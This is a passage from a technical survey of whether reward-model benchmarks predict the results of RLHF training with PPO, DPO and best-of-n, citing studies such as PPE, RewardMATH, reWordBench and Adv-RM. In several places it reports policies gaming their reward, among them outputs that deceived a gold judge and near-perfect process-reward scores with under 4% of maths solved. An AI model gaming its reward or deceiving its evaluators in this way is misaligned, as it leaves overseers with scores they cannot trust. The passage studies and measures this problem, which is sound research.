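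The RewardBench 2 results show the same effect. Across the 17 reward models used for PPO, benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.92 with best-of-16 results. Among the eight Tulu-based models with matching data and scores above 55, the correlation is only 0.35.

The reinforcement learning runs are also too few to show whether the benchmark predicts results. Among the nine matching reward models, the correlation between the benchmark and the PPO average is $-0.26$, with an approximate 95% interval from $-0.79$ to 0.49, so the data fit a moderately useful benchmark about as well as a useless one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can account for a particular user's preferences, also seems to have too few data points. Its rank correlations are 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, higher than those of the two benchmarks it is compared with.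 However, these values match a ranking of just six reward models, for which a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

Results also depend on which checkpoint is reported. Malik and colleagues tried various settings and reported the best intermediate checkpoint from each PPO experiment. This is a fair way to measure how much a reward model can help, but it hides what happens after the peak, so a reward model that later causes a collapse can get the same result as one that remains reliable. Finding the best checkpoint also requires good downstream tests, and the choice of tests affects which checkpoint looks best. Ivison and colleagues found that further PPO training improved AlpacaEval scores while GSM8K and instruction-following scores fell.

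## Do benchmark scores predict results when the policy is trained with DPO?

In DPO, the reward model only has to rank responses, so small gaps between its scores can't slow training as they can under PPO. Benchmarks also test ranking, so benchmark accuracy should predict results better for DPO than for PPO.

Two experiments that tested this got conflicting results. In one, reward models labelled samples from the initial policy once, before training, and the more accurate models tended to produce better policies. In the other, judges labelled fresh samples throughout training, and the more accurate type of judge usually produced the worse policy.

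### The two test sets in Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to predict how well a policy will perform after training with a given reward model. Its first test set contains 16,038 votes on answers from 20 well-known models. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, where the reward model agrees with the voter.

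The same votes also give coarser measures. For example, one can use the reward model to pick the winner of every contest, rank the 20 models by their wins, and compute the rank correlation with the ranking from people's votes.

Voters often prefer the longer answer. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel agrees with 59.8% of all votes but only 6.1% of those where the shorter answer won, so it seems to do little more than pick the longer answer. Three of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues later used for training were less accurate than this baseline.

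The second test set measures whether a reward model can tell a language model's right answers from the same model's wrong ones. Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each answered every one of their prompts 32 times. The prompts come from tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following, where software can check the answers. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. The wrong answers are mistakes the models made on their own, and a reward model can't get a pair right just by recognising which model wrote which answer.

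From these answers they draw best-of-$K$ curves. If $g$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\hat R$ is the reward model's score, the curve shows

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{s\in S_K}\hat R(s)\big)\Big]$$

for random sets $S_K$ of $K$ answers, with $K$ from 1 to 32. A perfect reward model's curve always rises, while a real one's can peak and then fall. Frick and colleagues record the highest point, the value at $K = 32$, and the average squared error relative to perfect selection. They also measure how well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

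How far a curve falls depends on which model wrote the answers. On Llama 3's answers, the average result for InternLM2-7B-Reward drops from 0.608 at the peak to 0.581 at $K = 32$. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, it drops from 0.565 to 0.462. Testing this reward model only on Llama 3's answers would greatly underestimate the drop on Haiku's.

The curves probably cover only the early part of the distribution shift. Frick and colleagues think selecting from 32 samples moves the distribution about as far as PPO does, but best-of-32 produces a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n.

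### Nine policies rated by people

To test the benchmark, Frick and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO nine times, using labels from a different reward model each time. They chose popular, general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model ranked the same responses. The top-ranked response became the preferred response, and one from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. The drawn ranks were the same for all nine reward models, so the resulting policies differ only because of the labels and chance.

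They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena alongside three unaltered Llama models and collected 12,190 blind votes over six days in September 2024. The ratings come from a Bradley-Terry model, scaled so that a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of contests.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Rank correlation over 20 models | Best-of-K score | Rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
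| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.650 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 0.579 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 0.573 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 0.597 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 0.567 | 1189 |
| None (policy before DPO) | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 0.566 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 0.598 | 1173 |
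| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.547 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 0.574 | 1172 |

Each rating is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of contests. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. Four of the nine policies have slightly lower ratings than the model had before training, though the differences are within the margin of error. So a developer could pick a reward model from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, run DPO, and gain nothing that voters would notice.

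### Which metrics tracked the ratings?

Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, and they report a correlation of 0.77 for the benchmark. Maths was the most informative of the five subjects with checkable answers. The published scores give the following correlations with the policy ratings:

| Measure | All nine reward models | Without the two Athene models |
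|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human votes | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy on maths answers | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Average accuracy on checkable answers | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Best-of-K score | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation over 20 models | −0.05 | −0.62 |

A reward model can rank language models well and still be a poor source of training labels. Skywork's Gemma-based reward model had the highest rank correlation of the nine but the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the policy trained on its labels did no better than the untrained one. Ranking 20 models averages over thousands of comparisons, so many errors cancel out, but DPO trains on each label separately. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the launch post for PPE, therefore recommends accuracy for choosing a training signal and rank correlation for choosing a judge to compare models.

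The fall at the end of the best-of-K curve did not predict the ratings either. InternLM2-7B-Reward had the largest average fall of the nine reward models across the four models that generated the answers, yet it produced the third-best policy. InternLM2-20B-Reward had the smallest fall, but its policy did not improve. Frick and colleagues suggest that overoptimisation matters less here because the DPO data were fixed in advance. A policy trained with PPO would be more likely to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

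They also found that a reward model's performance on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average performance did. Scoring each reward model by its performance near its worst category raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. They take this to mean that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, but an increase this small could easily be due to chance.

### The limits of nine reward models

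Nine reward models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 is 0.08 to 0.93. Without the two Athene models, that correlation falls to 0.28, with an interval of −0.60 to 0.85. Four of the benchmark's authors had also worked on Athene. If Athene's training data resemble Chatbot Arena votes, the benchmark and the policy ratings would both favour it.

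Frick and colleagues also compared the ratings with 74 combinations of metric and category. If all 74 were independent and unrelated to the ratings, there would still be a roughly 40% chance that at least one correlation reached 0.77. The chance is lower in practice because the combinations overlap a great deal, but the highest of so many correlations probably overstates how well the benchmark would predict results for new reward models.

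The benchmark also has an advantage in predicting the policy ratings, because its votes and those ratings both come from Chatbot Arena. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from the pool of 50,000 contests that also supplied the benchmark. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the correlations with the human-vote metrics fell slightly, while those with the metrics based on checkable answers didn't change. The overlap is useful to a developer who wants to please Chatbot Arena voters, but it makes the correlation with human votes weaker evidence for other purposes.

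RewardBench did worse, with scores that correlated negatively with the policy ratings. All nine reward models came from the upper part of the RewardBench leaderboard, so the comparison has the shortlist problem described for RewardBench 2. If the true correlation within such a shortlist were 0.3, a sample of nine would still give a negative correlation about a fifth of the time, so this result doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score is a bad sign. PPE didn't have this problem, since nobody had selected the reward models by their PPE scores.

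### Judges that reason first, in online DPO

A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning about the two responses. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested whether such reasoning helps when the judge labels fresh samples during training. They chose creative writing, where no answer key exists, and used Qwen3 models throughout:

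1. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This gold judge answers without reasoning, and it agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
2. The gold judge relabelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, which became the training data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, an answer-only judge learned the verdicts by supervised fine-tuning, and a thinking judge learned by GRPO to reason its way to the gold judge's verdict.
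3. Each judge supplied the labels for online DPO. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the trainer discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.
4. Every ten steps, for about 460 steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others, and these comparisons gave the policy an Elo rating on the same kind of scale as Chatbot Arena's.

On stored stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. In training, the order usually reversed. The table shows how far the peak rating with an answer-only judge exceeded the peak with a thinking judge of the same size:

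| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only at the peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained with answer-only judges scored higher than the others in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead over all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of contests. They also lost fewer points between the peak and the end of training, an average of 60 compared with 130 for the others.

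The eight settings are not independent, since four of them use the same two 4-billion-parameter judges. Each combination of policy and judge had a single training run, so the intervals reflect only the stored comparisons between stories, not variation between training runs. Individual snapshots are also noisy. In a related comparison with separately fitted ratings, one policy's rating rose by 128 points in ten steps, about as much as the average lead. Averaging each run's five best snapshots reduces this noise and gives the same seven-to-one result, with an average lead of 107 points.

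A second experiment by Raychev and colleagues isolates the effect of accuracy better because the judges share a format and a training method. They saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better. This is again one run per judge, so it shows that the most accurate checkpoint needn't be the best choice, but not how often that happens.

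Large differences in judge accuracy did affect how high the policy's score peaked. The policy trained with the off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter thinking model, which was about 60% accurate, peaked at 542 points. The policy trained with the fully trained thinking judge, which was more than 80% accurate, peaked at 803. But the second policy later fell to 501 while its judge's ratings of it kept rising, so it was slightly behind the first policy at the end of the shared window.

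### Why equally accurate judges can train different policies

Raychev and colleagues give a short derivation that helps explain these results. Take a pair of responses and let $\Delta$ be the log-probability lead of the truly better one, measured relative to the reference model. With the correct label the DPO loss is $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and with the wrong label it is $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Because $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$, the two gradients differ by

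$$\nabla_\theta \ell_- - \nabla_\theta \ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta.$$

The damage from a wrong label therefore depends on how much, and in which direction, that pair changes the policy's parameters. Suppose two judges each mislabel 20 pairs in 100, so both score 80% on a benchmark, and every pair changes the parameters by the same amount. If one judge's mistakes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their combined effect is about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, times that of a single mistake. If the other judge's mistakes all favour the same feature, such as a dramatic opening, their combined effect can be up to 20 times that of one mistake.

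The judge also influences which pairs the policy trains on. If a judge's preference changes when the two stories swap positions, that pair is dropped, so two judges can produce different training sets from the same samples. Static accuracy doesn't capture this effect. Raychev and colleagues offer both points as possible explanations because they lacked the data to measure how much either contributed.

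### How far can the gold ratings be trusted?

The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time on stories that people wrote, but nobody checked its judgement of the trained policies' stories against human opinion. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories at the answer-only peak began with the same line. Human readers who saw several of these stories would probably like them less than the gold judge's ratings imply.

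Raychev and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the peak snapshots in two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, interval 41.7% to 63.1%). They call this inconclusive, and it doesn't settle which type of judge is better. But the gold judge's ratings in those settings imply that the answer-only policies should win about 60 of the 80, so Qwen3-235B's choices suggest that their advantage is much smaller than those ratings indicate, if it exists at all.

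The two types of judge also differ in how they were trained, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by GRPO, as well as in whether they reason. The answer-only judges share both their format and their training method with the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that, on unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges fall back on preferences inherited from their original models. If so, the gold judge and the answer-only judges might agree with each other for reasons unrelated to quality.

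*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite ranking with a different gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers. The study trained policies with GRPO instead of DPO. After fine-tuning, its reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in static agreement with the gold judge than they did when used to train policies. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges soon lost gold reward while their proxy reward rose. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold reward, though partly by producing outputs that deceived the gold judge. The reasoning judges had this advantage only if they had first learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

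In both studies, the more successful judges were those built most like the gold judge, so this resemblance may explain the results better than reasoning does. This is only a conjecture, because the studies also differ in training algorithm and type of task. In both, static accuracy poorly predicted which judge would train the higher-rated policy.

### Labels on old samples and labels on new ones

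The two DPO experiments have almost opposite strengths. Frick and colleagues had people rate the policies, but their reward models differed in size, training data and base model at once, and those models labelled only samples from the initial policy. Choosing the favourite of 16 such samples is the same task as best-of-16 selection, for which benchmark scores also predicted results fairly well. Raychev and colleagues controlled the judges much more tightly and had them label samples from a changing policy, but used a learned judge to compare the policies.

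The timing of the labels could explain why accuracy was more useful in the first experiment. A judge's systematic mistakes can reinforce themselves in online DPO, but not when the labels are fixed in advance. Nobody has tested this explanation by using the same judges in both kinds of DPO and having people rate the results.

The type of task may also matter. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) report a strong correlation between accuracy on their maths benchmark and the results of training. The benchmark tests whether reward models can tell if five reasoning models' answers to difficult problems are right. Reward models that didn't reason at length scored 55.1% to 69.1%, while those that did, excluding the researchers' own, scored 73.7% to 78.7%. Differences this large in judging correctness are more likely to carry over to the trained policy than differences of a few points in agreement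 about which story is better. This fits Malik and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on responses unlike the policy's own can mislead. The PPE samples closest to the policy's own responses come from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a close relative of the policy in the DPO experiment. Yet AUC on those samples correlates with the policy ratings at only 0.41, compared with 0.67 for AUC on Claude 3 Haiku's samples. With nine reward models, this difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that samples from a related model made a better test.

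Neither DPO experiment measured a judge's accuracy on pairs written by the optimised policy. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct how often their judges agreed with the gold judge during training, but the stored records didn't identify individual prompts and responses, so the researchers did not rely on the result. Frick and colleagues had much of the necessary data, since many of their 12,190 votes compared responses from two trained policies. They used the votes to rate the policies but did not report how often each reward model would have agreed with the voters.

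## Which tests given before training best anticipate the result?

The most predictive fixed tests so far compare several right and wrong answers per prompt, written by many language models. Two studies compared test designs directly. Wen and colleagues simulated the gold reward with another reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with maths problems that have known answers.

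### Policy regret and the normalised drop ratio

A useful test predicts how much a developer loses by optimising the proxy instead of the gold reward. Wen and colleagues call this loss policy regret. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average gold reward of a policy $\pi$, and let $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest values that any policy can reach within a fixed KL divergence of the initial policy $\pi_0$. Then

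$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}},$$

which is 0 for the best policy within the budget and 1 for the worst.

Nobody can compute $J_{\max}$ for a real language model, and it is hard to make PPO stop at a chosen KL divergence. Wen and colleagues therefore optimise the initial policy twice with identical settings, once against the proxy to get $\pi$ and once against the gold reward to get $\pi^*$. They then compute the normalised drop ratio:

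$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

If optimising the gold reward gains 2 points and optimising the proxy gains 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. A negative ratio means optimising the proxy made the policy worse. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, so the positive correlations below mean that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies.

If the reward model's errors were independent normal noise, the ratio under best-of-n would equal the correlation $\rho$ between proxy and gold at every $n$, so accuracy would determine the outcome exactly.

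### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. They measured a proxy's accuracy by how often it agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's stored response pairs. They optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct against each reward model on 2,733 RewardBench prompts, using best-of-1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty.

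The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also ranked the policy a developer would get by picking the most accurate proxy. They averaged one divided by that policy's rank, so always getting the best policy would give 1 and always the second-best would give 0.5. The result was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while a random pick among nine would average 0.31.

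These figures are less precise than 90 pairs would suggest, because all the pairs come from the same ten models. In an appendix on KL penalties, the correlation for PPO without a penalty is 0.48, apparently with the same reward models and settings. Repeating the training can therefore change the correlation more than most of the test designs below do.

Flipping labels also produces reward models of very different quality, which makes them easy to rank. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, the correlation under best-of-n was much lower than when they varied model size. They suggest that the reward models trained on different amounts of data were too similar, which is also the problem with ranking a shortlist.

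Accuracy can't determine regret even in this simplified setting. It measures how often two reward models agree, so it stays the same when the proxy and gold models swap roles. But Wen and colleagues found that the normalised drop ratio does not. Heavy best-of-n selection hardly lowered the gold reward when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but when it was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold reward fell for nearly all proxies, including some with similar accuracy.

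### Changing the responses and the prompts

One might expect a test to predict better if its responses come from the model that the developer will optimise. Wen and colleagues rebuilt the test with responses from one language model at a time:

| Source of the test responses | Correlation with best-of-n result | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, the initial policy | 0.64 | 0.65 |
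| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Tests built from the initial policy's responses had the lowest correlation with the results of best-of-n and the highest with those of PPO. Under PPO, their lead over RewardBench was smaller than the variation between resampled test sets. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the model to be optimised may not be necessary.

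The experiment's test responses came from the initial policy, before optimisation. Best-of-1,280 usually returns a response from the top 0.1% by proxy reward, but only about one random pair in 500 from the initial policy contains such a response. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether testing on the optimised policy's responses would help.

The quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues sorted each prompt's responses by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Pairs with a middling chosen response and a poor rejected one best predicted the results of best-of-n, while pairs with a very good chosen response and a middling rejected one best predicted those of PPO. They attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which makes it more important to rank good responses correctly.

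Sorting responses by gold reward selects those that a successful policy would write. A failing policy writes responses with a high proxy reward and a low gold reward, like the *Middlemarch* answer with the forged letter, and the sorting doesn't select for these.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The correlation varied less than half as much between resampled test sets. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. In a simulation with noisy labellers and a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses still helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

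The choice of prompts affected the two methods differently. Under best-of-n, results on maths correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts and at 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Under PPO, results on maths correlated at only 0.15 with accuracy on maths prompts, less than with accuracy on safety prompts (0.31). PPO trains one policy on all the prompts, so Wen and colleagues suspect that the different kinds influence each other. When they had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation changed little for best-of-n but steadily weakened for PPO.

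### Sixteen designs for a maths test

Kim and colleagues used 14 public reward models, including five process reward models, and two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each policy answered each of the 500 problems in the MATH500 test set 1,024 times. Kim and colleagues then fitted the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues' experiments to the quality of the selected answers. They measured quality both by a strong process reward model's score and by whether the answer was correct.

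Let $f$ be the fitted curve when the gold standard selects the answers, and $g$ the curve when the reward model under test selects them. Their "degree of overoptimisation" is the area between the curves relative to the area under $f$:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is its largest value. A reward model that selects as well as the gold standard has $\gamma = 0$.

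Despite its name, $\gamma$ measures the shortfall from perfect selection, not just the decline after a peak. If a reward model's selections always gain half as much as the gold standard's, $\gamma$ is 0.5, even if more selection never does harm. When $g$ stays below $f$, $1 - \gamma$ is a weighted average of the normalised drop ratio over all levels of selection.

Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would predict it. They tried 16 designs on the same MATH500 problems. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ eight of them explained, with correctness as the gold standard:

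| Right answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$, Mistral policy | $r^2$, Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite of the human solution | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One by Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | Three by random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
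| One GPT-4o rewrite | Nine by random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three by random models | Three by random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The top row shows the design of RewardBench's maths items. The bottom row shows RM-Bench's design, which averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers. In the other rows, a reward model passes an item only if it scores every right answer above every wrong one.

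RewardBench's human solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the GPT-4o rewrites, and GPT-4's wrong answers tend to be even longer. A reward model can therefore pass many items by recognising a style. On the Mistral policy, most of the improvement came from removing this difference and varying the source of the wrong answers. Increasing the number of wrong answers from one to nine added much less. Rewriting one answer in three styles also helped less than using three separate answers, probably because the three versions share the same reasoning.

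Wen and colleagues got much better predictions from RewardBench's own responses. They had the gold model decide which response in each pair was better, so the stored labels could not favour one style. Their reward models also differed more in quality by design.

### One right answer against nine wrong ones

A year earlier, the same research group (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a similar benchmark, RewardMATH, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. It sets one correct solution against nine wrong ones by various models. The group reports that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimised policies, while scores on RewardBench's maths items show almost no correlation.

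*AceMath* (2024), a report on maths models, notes that most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, while accuracy on RewardBench's maths items exceeds 95%. Part of this drop comes from the format, as with the four-response items in RewardBench 2, because the correct answer must beat nine wrong ones. A reward model that got each comparison right 87% of the time, independently, would beat all nine only about 30% of the time. The lower scores still have a practical advantage, because when most models score above 95%, their scores vary too little to predict much.

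### The limits of matching one measure

Kim and colleagues found that benchmark designs with a higher correlation with $\gamma$ generally predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. The design that best predicted the trained policies' results had an $r^2$ above 0.83 with them, while one that explained almost 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ had an $r^2$ of only 0.74 with those results. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law and advise using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark, but not as the only target when designing one.

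The drop from 0.83 to 0.74 could be chance, because they ran PPO with at most ten reward models per policy. With ten, the approximate 95% interval for an $r^2$ of 0.74 runs from 0.25 to 0.93. A better reason to follow their advice is that $\gamma$ comes from best-of-n on the same maths problems, so matching it more closely makes a test better at predicting best-of-n on those problems. Their scoring results also support this, since requiring every right answer to beat every wrong one predicted best-of-n very well but PPO less well.

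Another test design used three right and three wrong answers per prompt, drawn from several models, and covered coding and safety. Across nine reward models, it predicted best-of-16 results in coding better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, but with nine models, statistical significance requires about 0.7. RM-Bench's safety scores correlated negatively with the results.

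### Tests that alter stored responses

Another way to find a reward model's errors is to change the stored text in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, including paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors and wrapping it in quotation marks. One change swaps the answer formats in the maths items, where every right answer appears in a box and every wrong one under an "Answer" heading. This swap can lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

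The changes also altered the ranking of seven leading reward models that output a score directly. The model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

To see whether robustness matters in use, Wu and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data. One had an extra term in its loss that penalised it for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores:

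| Part of RewardBench | Standard model, original pairs | Robust model, original pairs | Standard model, altered pairs | Robust model, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model was better on all the original pairs, but the robust one was better on three of the four altered sets. Wu and colleagues then used both models for best-of-64 sampling and to choose responses for fine-tuning a policy. The robust model led to better responses in every setting, winning up to 59% of comparisons, so a developer relying on the original pairs would have chosen the worse reward model. But this is only one pair of models, and Llama 3 70B both judged the responses and wrote the paraphrases used to train the robust model,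 which may have favoured the robust model.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, also report a benefit from robustness. In reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models, their approach shortened the policy's responses by 40% and raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7%.

A useful test needs changes that should lower the score, as well as paraphrases that should not. *Reward Under Attack*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found that rewording a correct solution barely changed the scores of leading process reward models, but that these models often failed to detect deliberately corrupted reasoning. A policy trained on the scores learned to get nearly perfect ones while getting less than 4% of the maths right. A test made up only of paraphrases would have missed this weakness.

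### Searching for overrated responses

People have to think of such changes in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a policy to find a reward model's mistakes. The method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the adversarial policy receives

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

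The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the initial policy's responses, and $C$ is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. Because $\lambda$ is usually above 1, the policy gets the highest reward from responses that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low.

In a simulation with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target reward model scored a response above average but the gold model scored it nearly two standard deviations below average. The Adv-RM attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Outside the simulation, it succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. The overrated responses included text without punctuation and text with random words in the middle.

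A success rate above 80% against every leading model doesn't mean that ordinary training would find the same mistakes. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the proxy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, its responses met the same strict criterion on only 1.3% of the test prompts. Such high success rates also leave little room for ranking the models.

Correcting the mistakes still helped. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary response preferred to an adversarial one, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds of this, the search no longer succeeded, and policies could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

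The search depends on the second reward model being right where the target is wrong. If both overrate the forged letter equally and $\lambda$ is above 1, the letter's score in the search falls as they overrate it more. Like an ensemble, the search misses mistakes that the reward models share.

### Responses that a fixed test can't contain

The optimised policy's responses depend on the reward model under test. Two reward models with the same test score may push the same starting policy towards different responses, such as forged letters with one and long lists with the other. A fixed test includes both kinds of response only if its designers anticipated them or the models that wrote the test responses happened to produce them.

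A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because a flaw as rare as the forged letter barely affects accuracy at any test size. Giving the flawed answers more weight would help, but the test's designers would have to know which flaw the reward model overrates.

The right test also depends on decisions a developer may not have made yet. Wen and colleagues found that the pairs that best predicted best-of-n results differed from those that best predicted PPO results, and the policy PPO produces depends on the prompts, the KL penalty and the number of steps. A score fixed before training is the same for all these runs. Adversarial search generates new responses for each reward model, but it rewards a policy for making two reward models disagree, while ordinary training rewards only a high score from one.

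## How can a reward model be measured on an optimised policy's own outputs?

A developer can have the optimised policy answer a set of prompts, get independent judgements of the answers, and check how well the reward model's scores predict those judgements. Researchers have done parts of this since 2020. The labels are expensive, and a fall in accuracy is easy to misread because accuracy also falls when the answers become closer in quality.

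### Human ratings of heavily optimised summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. To find out how far they could optimise against one of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, they trained several policies on it using PPO with a range of KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

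Under light optimisation the summaries improved. Under heavier optimisation labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences and its predictions moved in opposite directions. One of the most heavily optimised policies was about 250 nats from the initial policy, compared with 14 to 18 nats for the policies in the main results. Its summaries were long and full of quirks, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using a learned gold model in place of human labellers.

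### A measurement protocol

A fuller version of this experiment would go as follows:

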